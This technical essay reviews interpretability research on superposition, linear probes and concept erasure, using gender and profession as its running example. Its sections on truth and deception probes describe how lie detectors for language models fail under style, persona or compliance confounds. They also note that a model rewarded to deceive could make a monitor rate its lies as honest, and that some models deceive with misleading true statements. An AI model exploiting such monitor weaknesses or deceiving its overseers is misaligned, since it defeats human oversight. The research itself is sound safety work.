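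In these experiments, overlap is a drawback of limited space, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also be useful. They trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text, treating each of 10,000 common words as a concept that is present or absent. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so related words often appeared together.

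Interference in such a network helps when the words that overlap with a target word also tend to appear with it, because they are then evidence for it. For example, "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", which is usually correct. When a passage mentions all twelve months, as a calendar does, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which prevents a false reading.

"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present, and context improved recovery in 81% of the passages containing the word. In similar passages without the word, a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal that it was present.

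This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Many training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Storing 10,000 words in separate directions of length 1 gives a sum of 10,000. If the network instead stores only the 1,000 strongest patterns of variation in the data, the sum is 1,000, and it can still reconstruct the words well if most of their variation follows those patterns. Words with related meanings clustered in a network with 200 dimensions, as Prieto and colleagues expected. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

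This result differs from the earlier toy model's because the data differ. In Elhage and colleagues' data, the relative strengths of the two members of a linked pair still varied a great deal, so a network that compressed the pair to one number could no longer tell them apart. In real text, many words share a few broad patterns, and each word can combine them in its own way. The months, for instance, overlap, but a linear reading still recovered 98% of their variation. They also formed a ring, because "January" occurs more often near "February" and "December" than near "August". This is one possible explanation for the rings that Engels and colleagues found in language models.

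Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable, because the data can then determine which concepts overlap. Without correlations, the overlaps are largely due to chance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between concepts across toy networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The angles in different networks had a correlation of only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

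For gender and profession, this suggests that a model might store "woman" and "nurse" in overlapping directions because each is evidence for the other. The overlap would improve predictions on average but make them worse for male nurses. Prieto and colleagues did not test gender. They also note that not all structure comes from words occurring together. They trained another network to predict the relative positions of pairs of American cities, and its internal representation contained an accurate map, even though no city was more likely to appear with its neighbours than with distant cities. The network had arranged the cities by their coordinates because the task required them.

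### Two networks that draw the same skull

The first two explanations concern which arrangement gives the lowest error. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that the route training takes matters too. According to their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, standard training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations with two distinct faults:

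- **Fractured** means that a network has several separate mechanisms for one concept and uses them in different contexts. It might count apples with one mechanism and bricks with another.
- **Entangled** means that behaviours which should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, changing the neurons for hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

The faults would cause different problems for someone editing gender. If a model had separate mechanisms for the gender of pronouns and the gender of names, changing only the pronoun mechanism would leave the edit incomplete. If the pronoun mechanism also influenced the choice of profession, changing it would have a side effect. So what Kumar and colleagues call "entangled" is closest to downstream coupling.

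Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Researchers can also draw each neuron's output at every position to see how the network builds the picture layer by layer.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, without having to aim for a particular picture, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind them to make the next generation. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into ordinary layers, copied the structure with new random weights, and trained the copy to draw the same skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error.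 The copy's image looks identical to the original.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' patterns are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the full set.

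Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors before anything resembling a face did, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished skull, so it never had to establish symmetry first. They also cite an older experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It produced larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

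Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so training that checks only the outputs does little to favour the tidy one. The argument is theoretical, with no experiments to support it.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was tidy in directions that don't line up with single neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation in its activations, and moved all the weights together along random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network and meaningful changes in the evolved one.

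A more serious objection is that a tiny network trained on one picture may be a poor guide to a language model trained on a vast range of text. Kumar and colleagues agree that this is a toy domain. They reply that the picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so it is not comparable to a single answer from a language model. This point makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the same fault appears when training data are far more varied.

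They also cite evidence from language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence, because the model might have had two ways of adding, or one that the second question failed to trigger. Studies that looked inside models provide better support. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead of general rules for the whole board. This finding supports the claim about fracture more than the one about entanglement. The skull experiments are also only indirect evidence about the side effects of steering, because they changed weights, while steering changes activations.

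### Whether larger models should be less mixed

Extra dimensions reduce crowding only if a larger model doesn't fill them with new concepts. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, as long as there were far more concepts than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of concepts stored, so each concept had as little room as before. Interference should fall once there are no more useful concepts to add. Consistent with this, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes minimal interference in toy networks that compress little and substantial interference in those that compress a lot. The most important concepts should get room first, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' model. Gender is probably one of them, since it affects every "he" and "she".

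If overlap comes from correlated data, it should also fade with size, though at different rates for different concepts. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the months became perpendicular to each other at a size where Roman numerals still overlapped. However, weight decay, which is common in language model training, can preserve overlap even when a network has room to remove it. A large model might therefore store gender separately from the weather but still partly together with nursing. Unbalanced biographies would also distort a researcher's estimate of the gender direction at any model size.

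The fractured entangled representation hypothesis gives no reason to expect that making a network larger will help by itself. More varied data might. As future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually represents symmetry once and reuses it. GPT-4's correct answer to the question about chickens could have come from a single method of adding or from a larger collection of special cases. If the hypothesis is right, a model's representations of rare subjects should remain the most fractured, because it sees the fewest examples of them.

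Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in such models, because extra neurons add little computation when most of them are inactive. Kumar and colleagues point out that several experts might each have to learn the same concept. If both are right, adding experts would reduce interference between gender and profession, but anyone editing how the model represents gender would have more copies to find.

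## Reading a concept from a mixed representation

A gender probe can score well on a layer that doesn't represent gender. Suppose a layer represents only profession, and gender and profession match in 90% of the biographies, as in the toy model. A probe that labels every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man will be right 90% of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that the layer contains something that predicts gender in that sample, which may only be a correlate of gender. It doesn't show that later layers use this information.

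### Why probes pick up correlated concepts

In the toy model, the linear discriminant tilted towards profession because the gender reading was noisy and profession supplied extra evidence. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can tilt this way even when profession adds no accuracy. They assume ideal conditions, where the two concepts occupy separate entries of the activation and the gender entries alone are enough to classify every training example correctly.

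The probe is a max-margin classifier. It chooses the boundary farthest from the closest training example, and this distance is the margin. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a line can separate perfectly.

The proof starts with a clean probe that reads only gender. The examples closest to its boundary are those with the faintest gender signal. Suppose profession happens to sort these few examples correctly by gender. When the probe is rotated towards profession by a small angle θ, with its length fixed, each of these examples loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of its distance from the boundary, about θ²/2, but gains an amount proportional to sin θ, about θ. For a small enough angle, the gain is larger than the loss. The other examples start further away, so they can lose a little distance without reducing the margin. The rotated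 probe therefore has a larger margin, and training favours it over the clean one.

For example, take four biographies, with a gender reading and a profession reading for each:

| Person | Gender reading | Profession reading |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 |

A probe that reads only gender classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting gender and profession equally raises the margin to 1.41, the maximum, so the trained probe ends up 45 degrees from the gender direction. That probe would give a new female surgeon with a gender reading of only 1 a score of zero, although gender alone would classify her correctly.

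The correlation only has to hold among the examples nearest the boundary. This is likely when female surgeons and male nurses are rare, because the people with the faintest gender signals in the sample will then usually come from the larger groups. The theorem covers one kind of probe on a fixed representation centred on zero, and it doesn't give the size of the tilt in a real model.

To measure the problem, Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a "spuriousness score":

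|1 − A/A*|

A is the probe's accuracy on the groups that break the correlation, here female surgeons and male nurses. A* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same groups, after the researcher trains it on people from a single profession. In the toy model, the difference-in-means vector correctly identified the gender of 69% of these people, while the true gender direction did so for nearly all of them. The difference-in-means vector therefore has a score of 0.31, even though its overall accuracy is 97%.

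The score requires labels for both concepts, which *Bias in Bios* provides. It also requires the researcher to know which correlated concept to check for. Knowing this is much harder for truth, which correlates with a sentence's wording, its likelihood and the speaker's goal.

### Early truth probes, 2023–2024

The first studies of this problem used models that are now several generations old, but the confusions they identified still affect later probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a set of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The rebuilt probes were right 81–83% of the time on statements about scientific facts, a topic missing from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun"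 into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than random guessing, since about half of the negated statements were true.

Training the probes on negated statements about companies as well as the original scientific facts raised their accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training set. They may have learned whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without a "not", so a probe for this feature would tend to label false negated statements as true and true ones as false.

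Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic. The vector t_G points towards the true statements whether or not they contain a negation. The vector t_P does so only among affirmative statements, and its direction reverses among negated ones.

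Among affirmative statements, true and false differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-in-means vector from these statements alone mixes the two directions. Among negated statements they differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Reading that difference along t_G + t_P gives

2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero, and the reading does not separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the reading is higher for false negated statements than for true ones.

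Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from affirmative and negated statements together. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed. Their classifier was also 94% accurate at detecting lies that the models themselves had generated. Including both kinds of statement solved the negation problem. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that generalisation to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

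Another group of methods tried to do without labels, because researchers can label what they know themselves but not what a model knows. The best-known, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and presents it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then looks for a probe whose two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation, by minimising

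(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if either probability is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy both conditions. For example, a probe that detects whether the question mentions a nurse could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't, which would make both terms zero.

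The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which ones training finds. They asked whether film reviews were positive and randomly ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed". Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment, and many runs instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, this effect was equally clear only when Alice stated her opinion more emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, and predicted that later methods would also struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

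### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that distinction with eight probes from earlier work. They gave three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the false answers these personas gave to factual questions. The true answers came from the same models in their ordinary role as an assistant. A "lie" here is an answer that contradicts what the assistant normally says. That definition is open to dispute, since an actor reading a false line isn't lying, but it suits a user who needs to know whether the answer is true.

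Most of the probes separated the two sets of answers well on Llama, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Therefore, von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

They also built three tests in which a suspected correlate points the wrong way. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make the false answer the more likely one. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief. In the compliance test, the model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. These are the AUROCs for several of the probes on Llama:

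| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
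| The same formats, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The third probe was trained on data that held the prompt constant, and its score barely drops when the test does the same. But the data wasn't balanced for compliance, and on the compliance test the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The remaining one scored 0.956 on compliance and 0.000 on persona belief.

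The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to break these correlations. Its result when both answers follow the persona prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. They still expect further confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so some other confounder must have lowered its score.

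Other recent studies find the same dependence on training data. In an experiment on a small model in *Rift* (2026), every prompt for a lie began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that its probe may have learned this difference. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to 0.979–0.983, even for styles the probes had not seen.

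This recovery suggests that models represent something general about truth, which probes trained on narrow data fail to isolate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that truth directions range from general to specific to a single domain. Its probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies in settings that invert the usual expectations. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well.

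Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) are less optimistic about a single detector. Their universal deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect truth probe would miss this deception. A probe should also do better than asking the model. Anthropic got an average AUROC of 0.82 by asking models whether their own statements were truthful, and 0.88 with its best technique, which asked a model it had fine-tuned for honesty.

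### Do models think women are less competent?

Researchers can check whether a factual statement is true, but they have no ground truth for how competent a model takes a user to be. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tried to read this from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Their expertise vector is the difference-in-means vector for the two sets, and an activation's distance along it is the expertise score.

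They then took 100 work-related questions for each of 20 professions and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Besides the score, they measured the reading level of the model's answer, assuming that models write more complex text for experts. Several checks gave sensible results, with the score higher for adults than for children and higher for people whose profession fitted the question.

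The score also varied with attributes that should be irrelevant. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, which is not the usual stereotype. The answers' reading level hardly varied with race or gender, so testing only the answers would have missed these differences. Reading level did differ between high-income and low-income users. Mentioning a profession generally reduced the gaps.

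The evidence about gender is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The main text reports that expertise scores respond to gender and race, but the plot's caption reports no significant differences for either. Scores do differ within particular occupations, but the direction varies by occupation and model. In a separate hiring test, the models received 111 CVs with names that signal race and gender. Neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly between these groups.

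Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the vector affects behaviour by steering with it. Adding it made answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. In the hiring test, Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% with the vector added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 95.3%, 98.9% and 41.2%.

This is good evidence that the direction can influence decisions, but not that the demographic gaps do. For the question task, the researchers added five times the difference between experts and novices, which is probably a far larger change than mentioning a user's gender causes. The influence also may not be specific to competence. Their vectors for other job-related traits mostly pointed in similar directions, and adding the one for collaboration raised Llama's hiring rate to 100%.

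Even a reliable gender gap in the score would have two interpretations. Let q be the competence the model attributes to a user, let g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let the activation be

h = q·c + g·u

where c and u are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the model links gender with competence, it might set q lower by 0.2 for women, and a reading along c would show a gap of 0.2. Alternatively, the model might give both the same q, while the researcher's vector is c − 0.1u. The reading is then q − 0.1g, which also shows a gap of 0.2. An overlap of −0.1 between c and u would produce the same gap again, even with an uncontaminated estimate.

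Contamination could itself reflect a stereotype. The expert sentences don't mention gender, but they will activate the model's representation of "male" if the model associates years of study with men. But the model would then be inferring gender from competence, not estimating women's competence to be lower.

One control is to balance the sentences so that "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" appear equally often in the expert and novice sets, which should largely cancel gender out of the vector. If the gap then disappears, it was due to contamination; otherwise, it is due to either a real link or an overlap.

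To separate those two, a researcher can make the expertise vector perpendicular to a gender direction. The gap is the dot product of the expertise vector with the average difference between the "woman" and "man" activations, so making the vector perpendicular to that difference would remove any gap, including a genuine one. The gender direction therefore has to come from other texts, preferably ones in which nobody's competence is at issue.

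A third control would test how a change of realistic size affects behaviour. The researcher would take the activation for "I'm a woman", replace only its expertise score with the one for "I'm a man", and check whether the answer changed more than it did after equally large changes in random directions. Fuentes and Mueller did not remove demographic directions from their vector, so their results fit both interpretations.

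### When an SAE feature goes silent

An SAE finds its features without labels, so it avoids contaminated labels. But a feature that appears to stand for a concept can still be inactive on some texts that contain it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one cause, called feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S".

Let a be the model's vector for "starts with S" and b its vector for "snake", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for "snake" is then a + b. An SAE with one feature for each vector would need both features to reconstruct this activation, at a total strength of 2. If its "snake" feature points along a + b, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty on active features is smaller, so training favours this solution. The "starts with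 S" feature must now stay inactive on "snake". The SAE can do this by reading along a − b, because (a − b)·(a + b) = 0. On other words that start with S, the reading is still 1.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives a hypothetical example of the problem, in which a "starts with S" feature is active on 95% of words that start with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who checks this feature on a sample of words would find that it works nearly every time.

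To measure absorption, *SAEBench* trains a logistic regression probe for each first letter and looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but the letter's main features miss. If another feature is active on such a word and contributes strongly along the probe's direction, it counts as having absorbed the letter. This works well for spelling, where the labels are certain. But a gender probe whose direction also partly represents nursing could make an ordinary "nurse" feature look as if it had absorbed "female".

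Absorption can occur even when one concept only makes another more likely. *A is for Absorption* showed this in a toy model, where the feature for one concept took on part of the other, and the reading for the other included a negative amount of the first. If the same happens with gender and profession, a "nurse" feature would contain some of "female", and the "female" feature would be weaker for women who are nurses than for women who are surgeons. Someone using the "female" feature to study stereotypes could wrongly conclude that the model represents nurses as less female, because part of their gender is in the "nurse" feature.

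### When the correlation breaks

A contaminated reading may do little harm if the aim is only to predict gender in more biographies from the same source, where the correlation still holds. A little weight on profession can even improve accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't show which people are misclassified. In the toy model, nearly all the errors fall on female surgeons and male nurses, the people an audit for gender bias must identify.

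The difference-in-means vector's average accuracy also falls if the correlation between gender and profession weakens or reverses. In a version of the toy model where the two are unrelated, half of the people belong to the groups the vector reads badly, and its accuracy drops from 97% to about 84%. If only 10% of people match the old pattern, it drops to about 72%. The true gender direction would remain more than 99.9% accurate in all three populations.

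Safety monitoring is more exposed to such changes, because the correlation may depend on the model's own behaviour. In much of the training data for lie detectors, a false answer also breaks an instruction or is unlikely for the model to write. A model instructed or rewarded to deceive reverses both correlations. The monitor could then rate the model's lies as more honest than its true statements, as most of the earlier probes did with the wrong sum in square brackets.

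Interpretability researchers also break correlations on purpose. An edit that makes a surgeon female while keeping her profession creates a case that is rare in the training data. A probe that mixes gender with profession would give an inaccurate measure of how well the edit worked.

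## Removing a concept such as gender

A company that doesn't want its CV-screening model to use gender could try to delete gender from the model's activations. Interpretability researchers delete concepts as an experiment. If a model gets worse at a task without a concept, it probably relied on that concept. Both the company and the researchers want to remove only the chosen concept. When gender and profession are correlated, no method can fully remove gender while keeping profession, because a person's profession is evidence of their gender.

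### Projecting out one direction

An early and influential attempt concerned word embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word, which produced the analogy in their title. They took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "Mary" and "John", subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and used the main direction of variation among the ten differences as the gender direction g. Each word w that ought to be neutral then became

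w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

The numerator removes the word's component along g, and the division restores its length to 1. "Nurse" then has a gender score of zero, while "queen" and "mother" keep theirs. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. However, the adjusted vectors no longer reflect that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

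Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also be indirect. In their embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because text associates both receptionists and softball with women. They measured what share of the similarity between two words disappears when g is removed from both. The share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%, as it should be, since pitcher is a softball position. But this measure counts only the part of gender that lies along g.

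Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether word embeddings still encode gender after the gender direction is removed. They used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without labels, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother". The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before the removal and 92.5% after. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words labelled 4,000 others with 98.25% accuracy before and 88.88% after. Another method, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can drop, left more gender information behind, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.53%.

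Removing one dimension out of 300 hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The toy model of biographies behaves the same way. Its activations are g·u + p·v plus noise, where g is now a person's gender (+1 or −1) and p is their profession. Removing the component along u deletes everything the model stores about gender but leaves p·v, which still predicts gender correctly about 90% of the time.

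The two clusters that remain may largely reflect topics rather than gender, since some of the most biased words in Gonen and Goldberg's test were "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-biased but are similar for good reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that the embedding keeps a second, hidden record of gender, but it does show that a CV classifier could learn to favour men from stereotypical words alone, which Gonen and Goldberg consider a more realistic danger than offensive analogies.

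### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing the gender direction by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier beats a guess based on the size of the groups.

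On GloVe, another public word embedding, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions left accuracy at 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions computed from hand-picked word pairs, each the difference between the words in a pair. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

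They also tested INLP on *Bias in Bios*, using activations from Google's 2018 language model BERT. A classifier predicted each person's profession, and they measured its "gap" for each profession, which is the share of women in that profession it classified correctly minus the same share for men. INLP reduced the root-mean-square gap across the 28 professions from 0.184 to 0.095, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.883 to 0.470. With simpler word vectors, the correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues had only lowered it to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text.

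With BERT, this took 300 classifiers, and profession accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some loss is to be expected when a method deletes that many directions to remove a concept with two values. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also proved that probes tilt towards correlated concepts, so each round may remove a little information about profession along with gender.

Some of INLP's apparent benefits also had little to do with gender. After INLP, the correlation between GloVe's word-vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same improvement by removing one well-chosen gender direction and then several random ones.

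### The direction a probe misses

A later method showed that a single direction can be enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a contest between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yᵢ, θ·P·hᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the gender label of biography i and hᵢ is its activation. Training alternates between changing θ to predict gender better and changing P to make the prediction worse. The method, RLACE, temporarily allows P to remove directions only in part, which makes the problem much easier to solve. These are the results for BERT on *Bias in Bios*, where always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time:

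| Removed from the activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Correlation of the gap with the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.81 |
| One INLP direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.82 |
| 100 INLP directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.60 |
| One RLACE direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.68 |

The second row is puzzling because the probe predicts gender with 99% accuracy, yet removing its direction leaves gender just as readable. Removing a different single direction reduces linear classifiers to guessing (last row), which contradicts the explanation that the model stores gender many times over.

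Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the difference to how INLP's classifiers set their weights. The classifiers are typically support vector machines, a kind of max-margin classifier, so their weights depend mainly on the examples near the boundary. How separable the groups are after a projection also depends on where all the other examples lie. Removing a direction brings the two group averages together only if that direction is parallel to the line between the averages, and training a classifier does not ensure that its weights point that way.

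The toy model reproduces the puzzle. Its best linear probe for gender has weights proportional to 10u + 1.74v. Removing that direction still leaves women averaging 0.62 along the remaining one and men −0.62, so gender can still be guessed correctly about 90% of the time. The difference-in-means vector, 2u + 1.6v, is a much worse probe but works better for erasing gender, because removing it makes both averages zero.

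RLACE had already shown that, for linear regression, the best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the labels. With two groups, this direction is parallel to the difference in means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compute that difference and project it out. On GloVe embeddings of feminine, masculine and neutral words, two such projections reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 34.9% after INLP and 33.3% by chance.

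### Equal averages and what they cost

*LEACE* proves that making the class averages equal is enough for linear erasure, and it is also necessary. If the averages for women and men differ, a linear predictor can improve on the best constant guess by adding a tiny weight along the difference between them. On average, this raises the predicted probability of "female" for women and lowers it for men, which reduces the error.

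Of the many transformations that make the averages equal, LEACE changes activations the least, whichever inner product is used to measure distance. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which inner product correctly measures the angles between concepts. The drawback is that LEACE usually moves activations at an oblique angle to the space they end up in, whereas a perpendicular projection moves them at a right angle to it. In the toy model, the mean squared movement is 1.78 with LEACE and 1.88 with a perpendicular projection.

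Both methods leave the same information in the toy model, namely the reading p − 0.8g plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.40. Apart from noise, the four kinds of people now have these values:

| Person | Share of the sample | Reading after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 45% | 0.2 |
| Female surgeon | 5% | −1.8 |
| Male surgeon | 45% | −0.2 |
| Male nurse | 5% | 1.8 |

The average for women is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for men is also zero. But erasure has badly damaged the information about profession. The correlation between the best linear estimate of profession and the true profession has fallen from 0.96 to 0.50. The sign of the estimate now identifies 72% of professions correctly, down from more than 99.9%. Almost all the errors are on female nurses and male surgeons, who were easy to classify before erasure.

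Noise explains only a little of this. If gender and profession have correlation ρ, then even without noise, a linear reading uncorrelated with gender can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with profession. This limit is 0.60 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.98 for ρ = 0.2, so erasing one concept barely weakens the reading of another when the two are only weakly related.

Removing only u keeps profession intact, but gender can still be guessed correctly 90% of the time. If we remove every linear trace of gender, we also lose much of the information about profession, even though the toy model stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions. This loss comes only from the correlation in the data, so separating the concepts inside the model would not prevent it.

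The guarantee also covers only convex measures of error, such as the one logistic regression uses, and not the number of correct guesses. Someone who guesses "woman" whenever the reading above is positive will be right about 62% of the time, although logistic regression would learn nothing from the same data. The averages are equal only because a few people with extreme readings balance the many with small ones. To handle such outliers, Haghighatkhah and colleagues designed a variant that uses a kind of median instead of the average. It has a guarantee about misclassifications, but is too slow to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

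Women and men can also have equal readings across the whole sample but different readings within a profession, as Ravfogel and colleagues warned when they introduced INLP. Among the nurses in the table, women have a reading of 0.2 and men 1.8. A classifier applied only to nurses, with its boundary halfway between these values, would correctly identify about 98% of each group.

### LEACE on real biographies

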